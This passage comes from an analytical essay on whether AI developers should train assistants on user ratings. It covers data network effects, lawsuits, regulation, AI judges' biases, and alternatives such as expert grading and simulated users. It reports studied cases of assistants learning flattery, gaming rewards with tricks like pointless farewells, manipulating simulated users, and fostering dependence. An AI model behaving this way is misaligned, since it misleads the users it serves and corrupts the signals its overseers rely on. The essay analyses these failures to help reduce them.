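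The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright have modeled when the loop works. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), firms compete for customers over many periods, and each firm's product improves as it gathers customer data. In simplified form, a product's quality is:

$$q = s + f(n)$$

Here $s$ is the product's quality without any customer data and $f(n)$ is what the firm has learned from $n$ customers. A firm with more data can win even if its $s$ is lower, but its lead depends on the shape of $f$. A latecomer soon learns nearly as much as the leader if $f$ levels off early, but has trouble catching up if $f$ keeps rising steeply. In an earlier article in Harvard Business Review, the two economists contrasted smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn a household's habits, with driver-assistance systems, which keep improving as they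 encounter rarer situations.

The Chai tests roughly measure $f$ for a chatbot. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data lengthened conversations by about 11 percentage points. If the pattern holds at larger scales, a developer with a billion users has only the same lead over one with 100 million as a developer with 10 million has over one with a million.

A better starting model can close such a gap. When Irvine and colleagues replaced their chatbot with a differently trained version of GPT-J, conversations became 16 percent longer without any reward model, a larger gain than a tenfold increase in data would have produced. In the formula, a modest rise in $s$ had more effect than a large rise in $n$ would have had.

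Data also becomes outdated. Meta's reward models were hardly better than chance at predicting some of the next month's choices, so an archive of old judgments gives a developer little protection against competitors. This helps newcomers, who don't need to match years of accumulated feedback, but it also favors the developer with the most traffic today, who can replace stale judgments fastest.

Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users, in which one person's data improves the product for everyone, from learning within a user, in which it improves the product only for them. An assistant that remembers someone's job, allergies and unfinished projects becomes harder for that person to leave, even if their conversations never train the model. A developer that stopped training on user feedback would give up some learning across users but could keep its memory feature. For many people,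 losing that history may be a bigger obstacle to switching than a slight difference in quality.

OpenAI's account of its growth doesn't include a feedback loop of this kind. Friar describes a cycle in which computing power leads to better research, better models bring more users, and their payments buy more computing power. She was explaining the company's finances, so she may have left out details of training. But users also bring in revenue, which a developer would still collect if it dropped user feedback.

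User feedback is most likely to give a developer an advantage in products like code editors, where users accept or reject a suggestion with a single keystroke. That choice is a fairly reliable sign of the suggestion's quality, and the developer can retrain on it within hours. The advantage is weakest on questions where most users share a bias, because more feedback doesn't correct it.

### Lawsuits, laws and lost trust

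The costs of keeping user feedback are rarer and harder to predict. Megan Garcia sued the companion app Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. Both suits allege that the companies designed their chatbots in ways that fostered emotional dependence. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

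A plaintiff could argue that a company knew its training favored harmful answers and released the model anyway. A court could accept that argument without deciding that training on user feedback is wrong in itself. The evidence could include internal messages like those in which OpenAI's staff discussed the sycophancy of the April 2025 update.

Suppose that training on user feedback leads to 100 additional serious cases a year, and each costs the developer $500,000 in settlements and legal fees. Although that is only one case per 10 million users, the $50 million total would cancel the entire retention gain in the example. The developer would still come out $11 million ahead after saving $26 million in fees and spending $15 million on safeguards, but with 130 cases it would lose $4 million. These figures include only what the developer pays, while most of the harm falls on users and their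 families.

Character.AI, a company built on engagement, was once valued at over $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported. The exact reasons for its decline are unclear, but it faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, had lost its founders to Google in 2024, had stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025, and had to pay for computing while competing with much richer developers. In early December it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for the platform, including adult users' data, subject to court approval. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Years of engaged conversations evidently didn't give the company a lasting advantage over competitors that buyers would pay much for.

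Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots, which form relationships with users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Legislators removed a part of the bill that would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other techniques that encourage more use. The final law therefore leaves developers free to train companion chatbots for engagement.

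In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules for humanlike chatbots that would forbid providers to make addiction or the replacement of social contact a design aim. Such a rule is harder to enforce than one requiring a reminder every three hours, because the regulator has to establish what the developer was aiming for. Training records could help, since they contain the rewards and their weights. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots.

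A developer may lose more money from lost trust than from any fine. If half a percent of users left because they no longer believed the assistant's praise, their departure would cancel out the half-point gain in retention. An A/B test can detect within weeks that people return more often to a flattering model, but a reputation for flattery builds slowly and affects the whole product, including the versions in the comparison group. A developer that relies on such tests will therefore tend to overestimate the net gain.

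### What developers promise about engagement

OpenAI says it doesn't try to maximize the time people spend with ChatGPT. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, an August 2025 post, it wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. When it announced ads in January 2026, it repeated the promise about time and also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Neither promise rules out training for return visits, which OpenAI has openly treated as a sign of usefulness. Its goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of 2025 was compatible with the policy on time spent.

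Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads, partly because ads would create an incentive to optimize for engagement. It argued that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Its published principles allow Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend improves their lives. Subscriptions still give Anthropic a reason to want people to return, and under its policy the company itself judges whether they do so out of healthy loyalty or dependence.

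Nie and colleagues at Meta are the most direct about their goal, which is to increase how often and how much people use the company's character chatbots. They present this goal as suitable for entertainment and social connection, and contrast these chatbots with assistants meant mainly to be knowledgeable and truthful. The distinction is reasonable, but people don't always keep to it. Someone may ask a fictional character on Instagram whether to stop taking a medicine, and the model that answers will have been trained on annotators' rankings of how engaging its replies were.

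## Substitutes and partial uses

A developer that stops rewarding its assistant for good ratings still needs judgments of its answers. It can get them from other models, hired experts, paid panels or simulated users. It can also keep collecting ratings but give them less influence.

### AI feedback

AI feedback is the cheapest replacement. In Constitutional AI, an early method from Anthropic, a model receives a question, two answers and a written principle, such as one about truthfulness, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices as it would on human choices. A model can also write a grading rubric for each question, a job that can take a human expert ten hours. In Lambert's example, a user requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, and the rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period,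 along with softer criteria such as engaging language.

Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to more than $10, and one AI judgment less than a cent. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured the cost of current AI judges, including typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The table shows how often some of these judges picked the preferred answer to 439 questions from public datasets. The expert's price is the $35 per judgment calculated earlier.

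| Judge | Cost per 1,000 judgments | Picked the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider (typed decision model) | $0.02 | 75% |
| Jev (typed decision model) | $0.04 | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.31 | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.59 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $7.28 | 80% |
| Expert, 15 minutes each | $35,000 | Not tested |

One expert judgment costs as much as 4,800 judgments from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The strongest models cost more. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, having Claude Fable 5.2 read 3,000 tokens and write 500 costs 4.4 cents, or half that if the developer can wait for batch processing. Willison (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same per token.

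Cheap judgments are of little use if they all err in the same direction. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased, and that AI data is the opposite. Lukassen and colleagues measured the bias of AI judges by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and counting how many more verdicts changed than when they simply repeated the question. Order was known to sway earlier judges but hardly affected the language models of 2026, though tone still did. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99 to 42 percent, and the language models showed a similar bias. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Meta AI's users, by contrast, gave more hearts to a bubbly chatbot, so a developer that replaced hearts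 with AI judges might end up with an assistant that is too dry.

Studies disagree on how answer length affects AI judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 models marked down padded answers, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the five models tested favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. Using several models as judges doesn't correct a bias they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of other models' wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of the answers, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

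AI judges can also favor agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five open reward models on questions to which a user had added a wrong guess. When a model preferred the right answer without the guess, adding the guess made it switch 12 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model and subject. The researchers tried to remove the part of each model's internal activity that separates agreement from disagreement. This lowered one model's rate from 50 to 36 percent on general knowledge but raised it from 76 to 89 percent on mathematics.

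The written instructions given to an AI judge can add to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers, and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained versions of a small Llama model with grading rubrics that either emphasized or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often. This effect is modest, given that the researchers had picked the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

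A developer can use a few expert labels to correct many AI ones. It has experts judge a random sample of the same answers, measures how far the AI judge is off on average, and subtracts the difference. If a share $d$ of the AI judge's verdicts differ from the experts', and the errors go about equally in both directions, then $n$ expert labels become as informative as this many:

$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx n \times \frac{0.25}{d}$$

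The 0.25 is the variance of a single label when two answers are about equally popular. When the AI judge and the experts disagree on 20 percent of answers, 3,000 expert labels combined with AI feedback give as precise an estimate as 3,750 expert labels alone. When they disagree on 5 percent, the same 3,000 labels give as precise an estimate as 15,000. AI feedback therefore saves the most expert labor where the AI judge is already nearly as good as the experts, and the developer still has to pay people to label hard questions.

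An AI judge can at least choose which questions to send to experts. Typed decision models changed 30 percent of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9, so a low probability is a useful sign that an expert should check the verdict. However, emotional tone and fake citations on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. Using the probability as a reward is riskier, because a cue can raise an answer's score without changing the verdict, and the assistant can learn to use such cues during training.

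AI feedback works well even at companies with excellent user signals. According to Lambert, Cursor had a model check attempts by its coding agent, Composer 2.5, against a list of common bugs and insert a hint wherever it found a bug. Training then moved Composer toward what it would have written with the hint. But a model can't supply a preference the user never stated, and AI judges often miss fixes that only a user's complaint made possible. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

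### Experts grading real conversations

Experts can grade a sample of real conversations from users who have consented. Google's reviewers already do something similar. The sample can reflect changes in what people ask from month to month, and the expert sees the user's later messages, which often reveal what the first one left out.

Suppose that two experts grade each of 10,000 conversations a month, with the same pay, time and discards as in the $87 comparison:

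$$10{,}000 \times \$87 \times 12 \approx \$10.4 \text{ million a year}$$

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The grading would cost 0.02 percent of that. If the conversations were long agent tasks that took each expert an hour, the cost would quadruple but still be under 0.1 percent of revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue would have to spend half of it on the original plan, and would do better to grade only a few hundred conversations.

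A sample of 10,000 conversations is enough to estimate average quality precisely. If half the answers were good, the typical error would be half a percentage point. But if the sample is split evenly among 50 subjects, each has only 200 conversations, and the typical error rises to 3.5 points. A month's sample also has a 37 percent chance of missing a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. The developer can improve the chance of catching rare faults by drawing part of the sample from conversations with a thumbs-down or a complaint, and keeping the rest random so that it can still estimate the average.

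Grading by outsiders reduces the reward for flattery, but not for length or confidence. It can also miss some topics, because people who let experts read their conversations may talk about different things from those who refuse. Removing names and medical details can take out information the expert needs to judge the answer.

### Paid panels of ordinary users

A panel of ordinary people can ask their own questions and judge the replies. At $20 an hour plus the vendor's share, 2,000 people who each spent half an hour a month would cost about $31,000 a month, or $370,000 a year. If each judgment took five minutes, they would produce 12,000 judgments a month. The panel could include the kinds of people who never tap a thumbs button, and the developer could ask them to explain their judgments.

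A developer can get more from the same budget by choosing which answers people compare. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found that comparing random pairs wastes effort. Their best method borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results, and favors the pairs whose outcome should be most informative.

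Panels don't necessarily reward flattery. In Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, annotators slightly preferred less agreement with invalid moral claims. They chose from four answers at a time, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that they picked the single most agreeable one in only 5.3 percent of cases, though ties were common. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, annotators chose the less agreeable answer 7.7 percentage points more often than the more agreeable one. The researchers recommend using representative panels and checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training.

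Paid panelists who judge advice about their own lives will probably still share some of the bias that Cheng and colleagues found in people discussing their own quarrels. The developer can reduce this bias by having panelists judge the answers to each other's questions, but then loses the asker's knowledge of what they wanted.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person, often with a goal or preferences that the assistant has to discover. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight such practice environments at Salesforce for *UserRL*. In one, the assistant books a trip for someone who reveals preferences only when asked. In another, it has to find out what a vague request means. The simulated user writes the replies, but fixed rules decide whether the assistant has made progress, so the assistant can't earn a reward just by being pleasant.

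Simulating one user costs only 6 cents at OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol if the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000. Qian and colleagues also found that assistants trained with an open model, Qwen3-32B, as the simulated user still did well when the stronger GPT-4o played the user instead, although training with GPT-4o was faster and gave better results. The assistants sometimes did even better with real people than with simulated users, because people volunteered guidance.

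Developers can also simulate outcomes instead of waiting for them, as Liang and colleagues did to train a shopping chatbot. They can't easily do the same for advice about a divorce or a career change, because they would first have to know how the advice would turn out.

Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate simulated users when rewarded for approval, so a developer should reward completed tasks instead. But one of the Salesforce environments rewards the assistant for persuading a user who holds the opposite view, and a developer worried about manipulation may want to leave it out. Simulated users also can't reveal needs that their designers didn't think of and the underlying model doesn't generate.

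### What search engines did with clicks

A developer could try to correct the bias in user feedback instead of replacing it, as search engines did with clicks. In an experiment published in 2005, the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tracked the eyes of students using Google and secretly reordered the results for some of them. Students still tended to click the top result even when a more relevant one was below it, so a click partly reflected the result's position.

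Joachims and other colleagues later showed how to correct for this. They weight each click at position $k$ by $1/p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that a user looks at that position. Suppose users look at the first result 80 percent of the time and the fifth 20 percent. Eighty clicks on the first then count as 100, and 40 clicks on the fifth count as 200, so the fifth result is probably more relevant. The search engine can estimate $p_k$ by swapping results at random and seeing how the clicks change.

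An assistant's developer can use the same method for some biases, for example by randomizing which of two answers appears on the left or weighting hearts by subject. This is harder for flattery, which is part of the answer. A search engine can show the same page in first and fifth place, but a developer can't show the same advice with and without praise and be sure that nothing else has changed.

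Ranking by clicks only reorders pages that other people wrote, whereas training on ratings changes what the assistant writes. The closest equivalent in search is clickbait, which publishers write to attract clicks. Adjusting click data for a result's position doesn't correct for clickbait, because a misleading headline attracts clicks from any position.

Search companies kept using human judges alongside click data. Google pays thousands of people to rate results against published guidelines, and uses their ratings to evaluate changes to its search engine. These raters can check whether a page is accurate, which can't be judged from clicks. Similarly, the more the bias in user feedback comes from an assistant's answer itself, the more the developer needs judgments from outside the conversation.

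### Finding faults and choosing versions

The safest use of ratings is to find faults. An employee reads conversations that users rated thumbs-down and decides whether anything was wrong. The main expense is staff time, though an AI judge can sort the complaints first for a fraction of a cent each. The ratings aren't used as rewards, so a user who is angry about a justified refusal does no harm. But this method misses flattery that users enjoy, because they don't complain about it.

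Using ratings to choose between versions is riskier. Suppose a developer builds several versions that differ randomly in quality and in flattery, and that both raise ratings. Let $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_F$ be the typical amounts by which quality and flattery make the versions' ratings differ. If these differences are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the version with the highest rating owes this much of its lead over the average to flattery:

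$$e_n \, \frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_F^2}}$$

The factor $e_n$ grows slowly with the number of versions and is 1.16 for five. If $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_F$ are both one rating point, the best-rated of five versions gains 0.82 points from better answers and 0.82 points from flattery. If the developer starts each round from the previous winner, four releases in a year add 3.3 points of flattery, even though no version was trained on ratings.

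A release test still applies much weaker pressure than training does. Meta's training with hearts ran for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, and the method kept the best of four answers. That is over a million small selections, some of them for hearts. Choosing one of five versions for release is a single selection. A release test also can't create a new kind of flattery, because it only chooses among versions that already exist.

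A developer can further weaken the pressure toward flattery by removing versions that fail a separate sycophancy test before comparing the rest. If this halves $\sigma_F$, the winner gains only 0.26 points from flattery and 1.04 from quality. OpenAI had no such test when it released its sycophantic update after a favorable A/B test. Adding return visits to the comparison would not have the same effect, since flattery can raise those too.

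Han and colleagues suggest blocking any version that is predicted to receive fewer hearts, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. This selects less strongly for pleasing answers than releasing the version with the most hearts, because a version can pass without gaining any. But it would also block a version that flattered users less than the current one, because it would receive fewer hearts. A fall in ratings should therefore lead to an investigation rather than an automatic rejection.

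### Asking again later

A developer could also collect delayed ratings routinely by asking a random sample of users a few weeks after they receive an answer whether it helped. Sending the question costs almost nothing, but some users will find it annoying.

Users who reply may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the advice worked for 70 percent of users, and that 6 percent of those users reply, but only 3 percent of the users it failed do. Among the replies, the advice would appear to have worked 82 percent of the time. The developer could measure this distortion by paying a small random group of users to answer. Paying 1,000 people $5 each would cost $5,000.

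Delayed ratings concern an old version of the model, so the developer can best use them to learn which immediate signals to trust. If thumbs-up ratings for recipes match users' later verdicts but those for relationship advice don't, the developer can keep the recipe ratings and ignore the relationship ones. A delayed rating of one piece of advice is also easier to connect to a particular answer than user retention is.

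### A small weight or a threshold

A developer that wants to keep ratings as a reward can give them a small weight. In the simple model of flattery used earlier, cutting the weight to a third cuts the flattery to a third and the harm to a ninth. Meta's experiment allows a rough check of this, because hearts had a weight of 0.3 in one version and 0.1 in another.

| Change from the version without hearts | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.1 | Share that remained at 0.1 |
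|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hearts | 28% | 9.7% | 35% |
| Loss in helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.07 | 28% |
| Extra messages with "bye" | 2.1 points | 1.3 points | 62% |
| Fewer follow-up questions | About half | About half | About all |

The gain in hearts shrank roughly as expected, but helpfulness recovered less than the model predicts, and the odd habits barely decreased. A small weight on hearts limits the damage but may not prevent an assistant from learning an easy trick like saying goodbye, which lowers its other rewards only slightly.

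Han and colleagues propose a different rule, which they haven't tested. The reward for pleasing would count only when the helpfulness score is already high. With $H$ for helpfulness, $P$ for pleasing, $w$ for the weight and $\tau$ for the threshold, the reward is:

$$R = \begin{cases} H + wP & \text{if } H \ge \tau \\ H & \text{if } H < \tau \end{cases}$$

The table uses invented scores, a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.7.

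| User's message and reply | Helpfulness | Pleasing | Simple sum | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish: says goodbye | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Gibberish: asks what the user meant | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Quarrel: tells the user they were right | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Quarrel: points out the user's mistake | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The threshold rules out the pointless farewell, which the simple sum would have rewarded, but the flattering reply about the quarrel is just helpful enough to pass. A stricter rule could count the reward for pleasing only if an answer's helpfulness is within 0.05 of the best available. The candid reply would then score 1.20 and the flattering one 0.75, and the reward for pleasing would only affect the choice between answers of nearly equal helpfulness.

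Either rule works only if the helpfulness score is lower for flattering replies. If the experts whose labels produce that score also prefer the flattering reply, no threshold will help, so this option saves little on paid labels.

### The options compared

The costs in the table rest on the assumptions given above.

| Option | Cost | What it keeps | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Under 5 cents per judgment | Speed, scale and on-policy data | Tone, length and agreement, often shared by several judges |
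| Experts grading real conversations | $10.4 million a year for 10,000 a month | Real tasks and checks of accuracy | Long, confident answers; users who refuse consent are missing |
| Paid panel | $370,000 a year for 12,000 judgments a month | People's own wishes, including those who never rate | Flattery, when members judge advice about themselves |
| Simulated users | About 6 cents per conversation | Long conversations and known outcomes | Whatever the simulation leaves out |
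| Ratings to find faults | Staff time | Unexpected problems | Misses errors and flattery that users like |
| Ratings to choose versions | An A/B test | A check on real use | Pleasing answers, more weakly than in training |
| Ratings weeks later | Little money, but a long delay | Knowledge of the outcome | Uneven replies and people defending their choices |
| Small reward weight | Almost nothing extra | Some of the gain in ratings | Less flattery, but easy tricks can survive |
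| Reward only above a helpfulness threshold | Paid labels for a good helpfulness score | Users' taste among helpful answers | Any flattery that the helpfulness score misses |
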